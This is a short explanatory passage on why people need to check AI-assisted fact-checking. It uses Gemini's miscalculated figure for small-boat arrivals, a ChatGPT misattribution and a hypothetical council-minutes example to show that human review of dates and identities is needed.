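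A calculator or spreadsheet can recompute a derived figure, and a model can set up the calculation, but a person needs to confirm that the inputs cover the right period and the right things. On 4 August, Full Fact asked Gemini how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber, Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. Finding that mistake requires checking the dates the two figures cover, because repeating the subtraction would give the same result.

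**Checking that each named person is the right one** needs a human more than the other steps do, because a page can contain the right name and still not support the claim. Suppose the minutes record that a Councillor Pym presented the one-way scheme and that "J. Ellery" designed it. A model might take the presenter for the designer, much as ChatGPT credited Zelensky with his minister's remark. Searching for "Pym" wouldn't reveal the mistake, because he appears in the right document, at the right meeting. "J. Ellery" is also ambiguous, since it could mean Joan Ellery or John Ellery, the famous bridge designer. The official needs other evidence that fits only one of them, such as a council staff list from 1987 or the signature on the drawings.
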